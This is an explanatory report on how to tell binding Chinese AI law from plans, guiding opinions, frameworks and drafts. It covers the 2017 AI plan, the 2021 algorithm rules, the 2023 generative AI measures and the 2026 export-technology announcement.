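# Chinese AI plans and "guiding opinions" mistaken for binding law

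## What kinds of documents does the Chinese state issue, and whom does each bind?

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. The legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* records no official draft. The state instead governs AI through many separate documents, only some of which are binding. Laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules place duties on companies or people, and officials can enforce them with penalties. Policy documents set goals and assign tasks, mainly to government bodies. Foreign readers, who mostly read both in English, sometimes mistake policy documents for law.

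The AI Safety Governance Framework is a set of guidelines that is easily mistaken for binding law. A Chinese committee for cybersecurity standards published the first version in 2024 and the second in 2025. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, wrote that the second version "is not a binding regulatory document". But AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists the first version as "enacted". Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*, an entry in a similar tracker, files the second under "Cybersecurity regulation". The mistake is small and forgivable, since a database has to file every document somewhere, but readers who relied on these labels would wrongly expect a regulator to contact a company that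 ignored the framework.

### The ranks under the Legislation Law

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), passed by the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, sets out the short list of documents that count as legislation. Laws rank below the Constitution, and only the NPC and its Standing Committee may pass them. Only laws may govern certain subjects, including crimes and their punishments, the restriction of personal freedom, and the basic systems of taxation and foreign trade. Administrative regulations rank next, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues them to implement a law or to exercise its own constitutional powers. People's congresses in the provinces and larger cities may pass local regulations, provided that these do not contradict the Constitution, laws or administrative regulations.

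The lower rank that matters most for AI is the departmental rule (部门规章), which a ministry or another central agency issues. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has made most of its binding AI rules in this form. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified China's three most concrete and impactful regulations on algorithms and AI as the rules on recommendation algorithms, the rules on synthetic media, and the draft that became the 2023 measures on generative AI. The original Legislation Law let only two categories of State Council agency issue departmental rules, as NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explained while an amendment was pending, and the amended text adds "bodies prescribed by law". Provincial and city governments have a parallel instrument, the local government rule.

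Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry's departmental rule may add to people's obligations or reduce their rights only if a law, or a State Council regulation, decision or order, already provides grounds for doing so. A State Council decision can therefore provide the basis for a ministry's binding rule, even though the decision is not itself an administrative regulation.

Another statute, the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), governs which penalties each rank of document may prescribe for disobedience. The table combines the two statutes.

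| Document | Issuer | How it takes legal form | Administrative penalties it may create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Order of the President | Any, including detention |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Order signed by the Premier | Any except restriction of personal freedom |
| Local regulation | Provincial and city people's congresses or their standing committees | Announcement by the congress or its standing committee | Any except restriction of personal freedom and revocation of business licences |
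| Departmental rule | Ministries and other central agencies | Order signed by the head of the agency | Warnings, notices of criticism, and fines up to a limit that the State Council sets |
| Local government rule | Provincial and city governments | Order signed by the governor or mayor | Warnings, notices of criticism, and fines within amounts that the provincial congress's standing committee sets |
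| Any other document | Any body | Circular, notice, announcement and so on | None |

The modest powers to set penalties in the rows for departmental and local government rules apply where no higher text covers the conduct. Where a law or administrative regulation already punishes the conduct, a rule may add detail but must stay within the acts, types of penalty and range of penalties set by that law or regulation. A ministry's AI rule can therefore lead to heavier sanctions than the ministry could create alone, if it refers to a law that provides for them.

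The last row rests on Article 16, which bars normative documents other than laws, regulations and rules from establishing administrative penalties. No plan, opinion or framework on AI can therefore expose a company to a fine by itself. But the article covers only administrative penalties. The statute's list of these includes warnings, fines, confiscation, loss of licences, closure and detention, but not refused subsidies, lost government contracts or bad marks in an official's appraisal.

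### Plans, opinions, papers and standards

The state's other AI documents fall outside those ranks. The most prominent are plans, action plans and opinions, which the State Council, the ministries and the Communist Party's central offices issue, sometimes jointly. One example is the State Council's 2017 AI development plan. This group also includes guiding opinions (指导意见), in which a higher body tells lower ones how to approach a subject, as the CAC and other agencies did for algorithms in 2021. The issuer usually addresses these documents to the governments and departments beneath it.

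Such a text can be far from optional for the officials it addresses. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang describes a 2011 State Council decision that capped the country's yearly water consumption at 670 billion cubic metres. Officials translated the cap into quotas by region, industry and product. They were evaluated on compliance and faced punishment for violations. A provincial governor therefore had good reason to treat the cap as an order, while a factory owner would have encountered it through the steps the governor's staff took to meet it.

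White papers and position papers give companies in China no instructions. The State Council's information office publishes white papers to explain and defend policy at home and abroad, and the foreign ministry writes position papers for diplomatic use, such as those on military AI. Both are good evidence of what the government wants others to think it believes. The English label "white paper" can mislead, because Chinese research institutes also use it for their industry reports, which are not state policy.

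A draft for comment (征求意见稿) is not binding until the issuer adopts a final version, which may differ considerably from the draft. Drafts are common because the Legislation Law requires the State Council to publish its draft regulations for comment unless it decides not to.

China's national technical standards are either mandatory or recommended. Those coded GB are mandatory, and under the Standardisation Law nobody may make, sell or import products that fail them. Those coded GB/T are recommended, and the state encourages companies to adopt them. The 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content is a GB, while the standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services is a GB/T. A recommended standard can still become hard to avoid, for example when a regulator uses it to judge whether a company has complied with a binding rule.

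The AI Safety Governance Framework is softer than either. Its third version appeared on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. According to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the standards committee TC260 drew it up with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), opens with principles and a classification of risks. It then pairs technical countermeasures with broader governance measures, and gives separate safety guidelines for those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI. An appendix covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The table of contents has no chapter on legal liability. The framework's stated aim, in the preface, is to build a practical consensus on handling risk.

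Companies would still be sensible to read the framework closely for signs of future rules. The Carnegie Endowment researchers thought the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations, and the regulator that guided the drafting writes most of the binding rules.

### Regulatory documents, the awkward middle

Regulatory documents (行政规范性文件) do not fit neatly into the division between legislation, which binds the public, and policy, which binds officials. They are not legislation, and the Legislation Law does not govern them. They rank below departmental rules, yet they affect the public's rights and duties, and both officials and the public treat them as generally binding. People often call them "red-headed" documents after their letterhead, and conservative estimates put their number in the millions. The fullest short account in English is *China's central government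 seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, by Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law.

That last point is official doctrine. In May 2018 the State Council issued a circular on how agencies must manage these documents, and its definition of them includes "general binding force". To qualify, a text must come from a government authority acting within its statutory powers, must be public, and must involve the public's rights and obligations. A plan that only assigns tasks to provinces would not obviously meet the test, but a ministry notice on how companies must file a form probably would.

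The same circular tries to stop agencies from making law by letterhead. Without a proper legal basis, a regulatory document may not increase people's obligations or impair their lawful rights, and it may not enlarge the issuing agency's own powers. Nor may it create licences, penalties or compulsory measures, demand needless certification, or set conditions for entering a market. For documents it calls "significant", Horsley lists five required steps:

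- an appraisal of whether the document is necessary and feasible
- public consultation
- a legality review
- a collective decision
- publication, without which the document is unenforceable

A regulatory document can have binding force and still be barred from adding duties if it may only fill in the detail of a duty that a higher text already creates. The circular's ban on creating penalties also appears in Article 16 of the Administrative Penalty Law, which makes no exception for documents that claim a legal basis. The circular's other protections depend more on the State Council's ability to discipline its own bureaucracy, and its record there is mixed. Horsley mentions documents that critics called "bizarre", including one that forbade employees to take holidays, and describes the circular as part of a continuing struggle. The detailed list of prohibitions strongly suggests that agencies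 had been doing these things.

Courts offer a second, indirect check. A company cannot sue to have a regulatory document struck down, but when it challenges a particular decision that an agency took against it, it can ask the court to examine the document on which the agency relied. This is called "incidental review". In 2018 the Supreme People's Court told judges to look for documents that exceed the agency's authority, skip required procedures, conflict with higher law, or add to the public's obligations without a legal basis. A similar route now exists inside the administration. ChemLinked, a regulatory news service, lists a section on incidental review in the Administrative Reconsideration Law that took effect in January 2024, which governs appeals from one government body to another. Both routes require a company to challenge its regulator over a specific decision, and many will prefer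 to comply.

Calling a document "binding" is therefore of little use without specifying whom it binds and by what sanction. The 2018 circular binds government agencies, although it is not legislation. The water cap bound officials through their appraisals, and a departmental rule binds companies through fines. A statute can have almost no direct effect on companies. For example, Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which covers AI, requires the state to support innovation and strengthen ethics and safety supervision. Legal 500 finds no detailed compliance obligations in the article, though it gives later rules a legal basis.

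### How to read a Chinese AI document

A reader without legal training, or without Chinese, can usually tell what kind of document they have by checking six things: the issuer, the form of promulgation and its number, the addressee, the effective date, whether there is an article on liability, and the verbs. Titles are unreliable. Most national statutes have "Law" in their names, but some are called "decision", "regulations", "rules" or "measures", according to NPC Observer, a site that follows the legislature. "Measures" is also a common title for departmental rules and for documents that lack the rank of departmental rules.

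News reports can be imprecise about who issued a document, so it helps to check the original. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes the third version of the safety framework to "the Chinese government", but the official notice names TC260, a standards committee with no power to make departmental rules.

The form in which a document is issued indicates its legal rank better than any other mark. A departmental rule needs an order (令) signed by the agency's head, and these orders have their own serial numbers. The State Council's gazette lists the CAC's provisions on enforcement procedures under "Decree" No. 14. Another issue of the gazette includes "Measures" for connecting power generating units to commercial operation, which the National Energy Administration had issued under a circular. The titles suggest two documents of equal rank, but only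 the CAC's has the form of a departmental rule. A number is little proof of rank unless it belongs to an order, since notices, announcements and letters can also be numbered. The issue containing the energy measures, for example, also has guiding opinions on bond registration, which the securities regulator issued under a numbered announcement.

Central policy documents typically open by addressing provincial governments and ministries, while a binding rule has an article defining the companies or activities it covers and another giving the date it takes effect. An article on legal liability, usually near the end, names the penalties or the laws that supply them. If there is no such article, a higher law cited in the text may contain the penalties.

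Verbs are the least reliable guide to legal force, but they show clearly how much discretion the author meant to leave. The best evidence is Ang's study, which used a list of 184 keywords to sort 4,923 directives that the State Council and the Party's Central Office issued between 1978 and 2017. About 23 per cent were "grey", meaning that they were ambiguous or invited experiment, with words such as "explore" and "gradually". About 20 per cent were "black", which clearly endorsed something, and about 14 per cent were "red", which clearly forbade something, with words such as "must not". The rest were routine notices and the like.

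| Type of directive in Ang's data | Grey | Black | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 5% | 7% | 28% |
| Opinions | 37% | 30% | 8% |

So the verbs correspond only loosely to the type of document. Some opinions contain outright prohibitions, and a few laws are vague. Directives on new industries, which include AI, were the greyest of any policy area, at 59 per cent. Her data end in 2017, before any of the main AI rules existed. She also counted words across whole documents, so the figures don't show what any single clause requires.

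In an English translation, "should" may stand for a suggestion or an enforceable obligation. Horsley notes that the 2018 circular uses "must" (*bixu* or *yao*), where policy documents more often use "should" (*ying*). But the closely related *yingdang* (应当) is also the ordinary word for a duty in Chinese statutes, where translators usually write "shall". "Encourage" (鼓励) and "explore" (探索) are safer signs that nobody has to do anything yet.

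### A draft with a live duty inside it

On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry jointly issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which invited comments until 15 November on a longer list of technologies whose export China would ban or restrict. Even a careful reader could mistake this draft for binding law. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. MOFCOM told the press that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 restricted, according to answers reprinted by ifeng in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

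The list was still a draft and had not changed anything yet. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, which covers an earlier revision, explains how such a list works once in force. Exporters may not export banned technologies and need a licence for restricted ones. They can freely export technologies that are not on the list if they register the contract.

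The third part of the same announcement was not a draft and applied from the day of publication. Until the revised list takes effect, anyone exporting a technology named in the annex must (*yingdang*) first register on a ministry website. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and cases where the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity, including exports already under way. Exporters must judge for themselves whether the duty applies to them, according to the fuller answer in Yicai's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么* (2026).

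Companies acted on the measure at once. On 22 October 玉渊谭天, an account tied to the state broadcaster, published *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* to rebut talk that China was ending AI exports. It reported that the AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) relayed in English that access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would stay outside the controls. It would therefore have been wrong that week to say that China had banned AI exports or that the measure was only a draft.

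The six marks give a mixed but fairly accurate reading here. Two ministries issued the text as an announcement, not an order, and it states no penalty. But it addresses exporters directly and has a starting date, and the commerce ministry bases the duty to register on Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law. An announcement cannot create its own penalty, so any fine for failing to register would have to come from that law or the regulations under it.

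## What did the 2017 AI plan oblige anyone to do?

In the 2017 plan, the State Council told officials to organise, fund and report on AI work, but placed no legal duty on companies. It completed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July under a covering notice, Guofa [2017] No. 35, addressed to provincial governments, ministries and the other institutions directly under the State Council. The notice's only instruction to them is "please carefully implement", in the Foundation for Law and International Affairs translation, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017).

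### Goals, tasks and promised laws

The plan sets goals for three dates. The goals in the table come from *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

| By | Overall goal | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws and norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
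| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Initial system of AI laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive version of the same system |

The plan does not divide the yuan figures among provinces, ministries or companies, although they look like quotas. It also does not define where the core industry ends and the related industries begin, so the figures are hard to check.

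Most of the plan consists of tasks covering research and talent, the "smart economy", public services and security, civil-military cooperation, infrastructure, and large state science projects. Boxes list eight fields of basic theory and eight key technologies, and the surrounding text includes items as specific as smart fisheries, parcel sorting and AI courses in primary schools. Few of these items are assigned to a named body.

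The last column of the table gives the government's timetable for drafting rules. The plan calls for research on civil and criminal liability for AI, and for faster work on safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. A company reading this in 2017 could have guessed which areas would be regulated first, but it had nothing to comply with yet. Binding rules on particular uses of AI followed before 2025, but a general AI law remains unfinished.

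When the plan mentions companies, it usually uses the verbs "encourage", "support" and "guide". For example, it encourages large internet companies to build cloud platforms for manufacturers, and it offers tax incentives to small AI businesses. It comes closest to a threat in the part on safety supervision, where one line urges the authorities to "increase disciplinary efforts" against abuse of data, violations of privacy and unethical conduct. That line names no offence, fine or enforcing agency, so an official who wanted to punish a company for misusing data would have had to rely on another text.

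The plan's more definite instructions were for officials. It put a high-level leading group in charge of coordination and created an implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology. Officials were to break the tasks down, name the units responsible, draw up yearly plans and hold annual and mid-term assessments, so much of their immediate duty was to write further plans. The plan lists no penalty for a ministry or province that falls short.

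Ministries then issued their own plans. The education ministry wrote one for universities "specifically to implement" Guofa [2017] No. 35, according to the preamble in CSET's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, and addressed it to lower-level education departments. The industry ministry issued a three-year action plan, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as fleshing out parts of the State Council's document, with some concrete measures of progress up to 2020. Both plans were more specific than the State Council's, but they were still addressed mostly to officials.

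### How a wish list moves money

Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese technology now at the Carnegie Endowment, explained how such a document could matter without legal force in MacroPolo's *How China’s Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). He thought it misleading to compare the AI plan with China's high-speed railway programme, because private technology companies would do most of the work on AI, whereas central officials designed the rail network and state-owned companies largely built it. Both began with an ambitious goal from the centre. In about a decade, China had spent around $360 billion on 13,670 miles of high-speed railway, more than the rest of the world combined.

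Sheehan called the plan a "wish list". By his count, the strategic objectives took up 530 words in English and the tasks 6,704. Foreign observers concentrated on the objectives, which were too abstract to help a mayor. The tasks gave ambitious mayors hundreds of things they could try to deliver in the hope that Beijing would notice.

The incentive in this account is promotion. The Communist Party evaluates local officials, and the State Council's endorsement made AI a new way for them to stand out. They could offer subsidies, buy AI products for the government, or host demonstration projects. Sheehan gave several local examples:

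- The police in Changping, a district of Beijing, spent 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) on software for tracking people through security cameras.
- A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI venture capital fund and offered each company that moved there 5 million yuan ($794,000) in research subsidies.
- Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, worked with Baidu's self-driving project, Apollo, on demonstrations.
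- An engineering university in Shandong opened the province's first AI research centre, specialising in medical and marine uses.

None of these measures imposed a legal duty on the companies involved. A business in Nanjing could ignore the plan, though it would lose the chance to receive 5 million yuan.

Sheehan expected waste, probably tens of billions of dollars' worth. He also allowed for exceptions where Beijing kept more control, including AI chips, military projects and the choice of four companies as a "national team". The promotion incentive is the least supported part of the account. As Sheehan acknowledged, the exact criteria for evaluating officials are not public, so the incentive is an inference from how Chinese politics generally works. The examples show that local governments spent money on AI soon after the plan, but not that they did so because of it.

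The wish-list comparison had appeared earlier, in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a brief by the translators that DigiChina published with its translation in August 2017. In it, Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology law, argued that the plan lacked the single clear objective of a moonshot. He compared it to "a Santa's list of desiderata", with little idea of how to achieve them except by spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy.

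Creemers warned against treating plans like this one as a "paper-generating exercise", because drafting them uses up political capital and carrying them out takes considerable resources. Sheehan thought the Santa comparison was apt but gave the method too little credit. Their views are fairly close, since both expected the plan to lead to spending, and Sheehan also explained why local officials would do the spending.

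In the same brief, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster considered who inside the government gained from the plan. They saw it as the work of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and had linked AI to nearly every other notable science programme. A ministry may include a task to secure its place in a field, which is another reason to take the plan seriously as policy but less seriously as a set of commands. Triolo and Webster expected Chinese companies to be among the world leaders in several AI applications by 2030, but doubted that a government plan would be the deciding factor.

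### Did the provinces follow Beijing?

In *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng (2020) draws on Chinese documents and fieldwork to argue that the strategy is "a loose slogan rather than a concrete policy plan". In Zeng's view, the central government kept the slogan vague so that provinces and companies could attach their own interests to it. Much of what looked like obedience after July 2017 was existing policy under a new name.

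Zeng's best evidence is that 14 provinces had already announced 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council issued its plan in 2017. All 14 issued more after 2017, and many of the new plans continued or modified the earlier ones. So the central government had, at most, raised existing local schemes to national level. However, the count depends on a broad definition of AI. One of Zeng's examples is Guangdong's 2016 plan for "intelligent manufacturing", a related but different subject.

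Eleven provinces set 2020 targets for their core AI industries that added up to 344 billion yuan, more than double the national target of 150 billion. Shanghai's and Sichuan's targets alone would have been enough to meet it. Officials had divided the 2011 water cap into quotas, but nobody divided the national AI target, and the provinces competed to set higher targets.

Calling the 2017 AI plan a "loose slogan" seems right about the chain of command but wrong about the text, which is long and often very specific. The text does not clearly state who must do what, with what money, or under what penalty for failure. A province could choose the items that suited its industries and present them as implementation.

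The Singapore-based scholars Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh examined that process more systematically in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, using 580 provincial policy documents on AI from 2017 to 2022. They first compared the stated aims of central and provincial texts, partly by counting key terms. They then used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small numbers of cases. They scored each province between 0 and 1 on the strength of its AI companies, the strength of its research, its income per head and its political weight. They then looked for combinations of these conditions that tended to accompany certain outcomes, namely whether a province adopted a long-term AI plan citing the national one, how fast it did so, and how many policies, and how many kinds of policy, it issued.

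By May 2023, 24 of the 31 provincial-level governments had adopted such a plan. Seven had not: Hainan, Hebei, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Shanxi, Tibet and Xinjiang. Beijing, the country's leading AI city, was the last of the 24 to adopt one, after almost six years. Khanal and colleagues call the 2017 document a "mandated central policy", but provincial governments could go years without responding to it, and the paper mentions no sanction against Beijing or the seven.

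The provinces also changed the plan's purpose. The national plan refers to competition or competitiveness 14 times and to national security 8 times, while all the provincial documents together mention international competition 11 times and national security 4 times. Local governments wrote mainly about economic growth, and the competitors they worried about were often other provinces. Anhui cited other provinces' existing AI plans as a main reason for writing its own.

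No single condition was necessary for adoption. A province was likely to adopt a plan if it had strong research institutions, or if it had both strong companies and political weight. The results on speed are less reliable. The study lists Anhui as a fast adopter, but its own data show that Anhui took 623 days, longer than 17 of the other 23 adopters. The study also counts citations of the national plan, but a province that was renaming an old scheme would have cited it too. The study therefore supports Sheehan's view that uptake was selective and locally driven, but it doesn't establish how much the national plan itself added.

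### A target met three times over

Official figures show that China passed the plan's 2025 target for the core AI industry. The industry minister put the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), which is three times the target of 400 billion and already above the target for 2030. Caixin's *China’s AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026) describes the ministry's number as an estimate. Shanghai alone reported more than 550 billion yuan in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026), though the city may count more than the core industry.

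The Chinese AI industry's growth does not prove that the plan worked, because nobody can observe how large the industry would have become without it. Demand for AI rose across the world after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the long technology lists of 2017 do not mention large language models. Local schemes and private investment were under way before the State Council acted. An overshoot this large also suggests that nobody was using the target to guide decisions.

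The measure also depends on what counts as an AI company. Companies had good reason to call themselves AI companies once subsidies were available, and Zeng cites a Deloitte report claiming that at least 90 per cent of China's AI companies were fake. That estimate is so high that it may reflect loose use of the label as much as fraud. Still, some of the growth that the plan did cause may have been relabelling. A better test would compare similar cities that did and did not give AI early support, but neither Zeng nor Khanal and colleagues attempted one.

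### "AI Plus" and adoption targets

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, Guofa [2025] No. 11, also addressed to provincial governments and ministries. The opinions cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. They call for the adoption rate of new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

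These percentages set no quota for any company or household, though out of context they sound like a requirement to use AI. The opinions do not explain how to calculate the rate. Xinhua reported that more than 30 per cent of manufacturers with yearly turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025, but this is a different measure, so it gives only a rough idea of how much further adoption has to rise.

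Under the opinions, the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, coordinates the work, and local governments are to adapt it to their conditions. A private manufacturer that uses no AI does not break any rule in them. State-owned companies have less freedom in practice, because the government can instruct them as their owner.

### What the 2026 planning law changed

On 12 March 2026 the NPC passed the Law on National Development Plans by 2,753 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions (Wei 2026, NPC Observer). The law took effect the same day. Caixin's *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning* (2026) reported that the law gave "legal backing" to the country's main policy blueprints, which could suggest that Chinese plans in general had become law.

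Article 2 of the Law on National Development Plans defines a national development plan as the five-year plan for the economy and society, including any longer-term goals attached to it, so the 2017 AI plan and the "AI Plus" opinions fall outside the definition (Wei 2026). The law still affects them indirectly. Article 24 requires national plans for particular sectors to follow the five-year plan, and Article 26 requires the policies of ministries and local governments to fit that plan's direction for industry.

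The NPC was already approving five-year plans before this law. What changed is that a statute now fixes how officials must make, follow and amend them:

- Nobody may adjust a published plan outside the legal procedure. The State Council must propose the change, the Party's central leadership must agree and the NPC Standing Committee must approve it (Articles 20 and 21).
- Central government money goes first to the plan's major tasks, policies and projects (Article 27).
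- Implementation is an "important reference" for judging how well local governments and ministries perform their duties (Article 34).
- Officials who abuse their power, neglect their duties or act corruptly in planning work face liability under the law (Article 35).

The consultancy China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) interprets this as a shift of power to the centre, with less room for the local experiments of earlier decades. It also says that failure to execute a plan now carries legal penalties. That seems too strong, because Article 35 punishes misconduct and leaves the sanctions to other laws, so an official who tried honestly and missed a target would not obviously be liable. China Policy also notes that the standards of accountability for unauthorised changes are too vague to have much effect. If power is shifting to the centre, though, a future AI plan may leave provinces less freedom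 to pick and outbid than the 2017 plan did.

The law adds little for companies. Article 4 describes the five-year plan as guiding and regulating the conduct of "social actors" (社会主体), a broader term than the first draft's "business entities" (经营主体). But no article requires companies to follow the plan or sets a penalty for acting against it.

The law also does not use the terms "binding" (约束性) and "anticipatory" (预期性), which five-year plans have applied to their targets since the plan for 2006 to 2010. An anticipatory target is a result the state hopes for and expects mainly from the market, while the government creates suitable conditions. The government must meet a binding target using public resources and administrative power, and higher levels of government assign it to ministries and local governments as part of their work. The plan for 2021 to 2025 set an anticipatory target of more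 than 7 per cent annual growth in research spending and a binding target of an 18 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP.

In this vocabulary, "binding" describes a government's obligation to the level of government above it. A binding emissions target, like the water cap, affects a factory only through the steps local officials take to meet it.

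## How do China's binding AI rules differ from guiding opinions on the same subject?

In late 2021, Chinese regulators issued two documents on the algorithms that choose what people see online. The CAC and eight other bodies signed guiding opinions on 17 September. On 31 December, the CAC and three of those eight bodies issued a departmental rule, the provisions on algorithmic recommendation. The table compares the two documents, using DigiChina's translation of the opinions.

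| | Guiding opinions | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | Nine bodies, including the Communist Party's propaganda department | The CAC, the industry and public security ministries, and the market regulator |
| Form | Notice, CAC document No. 7 of 2021 | Order No. 9, signed by the heads of the four agencies |
| Addressee | The nine bodies' provincial counterparts | Providers of online services that use recommendation algorithms in mainland China |
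| Timing | About three years to build a system of governance | In force from 1 March 2022 |
| Algorithm filing | Officials are to set up a filing system | Certain providers must file within 10 working days of starting a service |
| Penalties | None | For some breaches, warnings, suspension of updates and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |

On openness, for example, the opinions ask officials to urge companies to disclose the basic principles of their algorithms. Articles 16 and 17 of the provisions require companies to tell users how their recommendations work and let them switch off personalised ones. Under Article 31, regulators can warn a company that does not comply, order it to correct the fault, and fine it if it refuses or the case is serious.

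Under the opinions, companies "should" set up a system of responsibility for algorithm security and answer for the results of their algorithms, but no sanction follows if they don't. The opinions also call for strict action against unlawful uses of algorithms, but leave other texts to define what is unlawful. Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) described the opinions fairly accurately in English, as "guidelines" that "urged" companies to act.

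Some articles in the provisions are also weaker than others. Article 12 only encourages companies to vary the content they recommend. Article 20 protects workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns, such as couriers, and Article 21 forbids unfair price discrimination between customers, but the provisions set no fines for breaching either. Article 32 leaves those breaches to other laws and rules. The fines in Article 31 apply to less prominent duties, such as filing, complaint channels and internal security systems.

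In DigiChina's translation, the provisions also place duties on the regulator. Once a company submits complete papers, the CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to accept the filing and publish it. If the papers are incomplete, it must give its reasons within the same period. Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, dates the draft of the provisions to 27 August 2021, three weeks before the opinions. The provisions therefore did not start as an attempt to turn the opinions into law. The opinions included an instruction to officials to speed up the writing of algorithm rules, but the provisions, which were the main such rule, were already out for comment.

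### The 2023 measures

Regulators have reused the filing system in later rules. The deep synthesis provisions, which the CAC and two ministries issued in November 2022, cover the generation or alteration of text, voice, images and video. They require filing, and a conspicuous label on synthetic content that could mislead the public. As Sheehan points out, the agencies finished them five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC published draft rules on generative AI less than five months later.

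Seven bodies issued the final measures on 10 July 2023: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has 24 articles, most of which place duties on "providers".

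A provider is any organisation or person that uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the mainland public, including companies that offer a model through a programming interface. A company, university or other institution that develops or uses the technology without offering it to the public is exempt, so a bank's internal chatbot would normally fall outside the measures. Foreign services are covered, at least on paper. If one breaks the rules, the CAC is to have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking it.

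The main duties are:

- **Training data.** Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must take effective steps to improve the data's accuracy and diversity.
- **Content.** Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that the law prohibits, such as incitement to subvert the state. They bear the responsibility of a producer of online content. When they find illegal output they must stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.
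- **Labelling.** Providers must label images, video and similar output as the deep synthesis provisions require.
- **Users.** Providers must sign service agreements with registered users, protect what users type in, handle complaints and try to prevent children from becoming addicted.

Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not define this phrase. A chatbot that answers anyone's questions on any subject could easily fall within it, so a provider in doubt has good reason to file.

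Article 21, on liability, relies mostly on penalties in other laws. Regulators apply the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, and other laws and administrative regulations. Where these do not cover a violation, regulators may warn or publicly criticise the provider and order corrections. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they may suspend the service. The measures create no fines of their own, but a serious breach of the Personal Information Protection Law can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its previous year's turnover.

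### How the draft was softened

The CAC published the draft for comment on 11 April 2023. The table compares the translation by DigiChina with the final text.

| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
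| Unacceptable output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no deadline |
| Users' identity | Providers must demand real identity information | No such article |
| Own fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The accuracy requirement mattered most. Developers cannot fully prevent language models from producing false statements, so every chatbot in China would have been in breach from its first day. Sheehan called the requirement "a potentially insurmountable hurdle". The final version requires effort instead, which a company can document, though a regulator can still decide that the effort was insufficient.

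Removing the fines mattered less, since 100,000 yuan is trivial for a large technology company and the other laws still applied. The deep synthesis provisions also still require an identity check.

The change in scope is harder to judge in English. In DigiChina's translation, the draft covers the research, development and use of generative AI products as well as services to the public, but the Chinese sentence can also mean that it covers only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. The exemption in the final text resolved this ambiguity in favour of laboratories and internal users.

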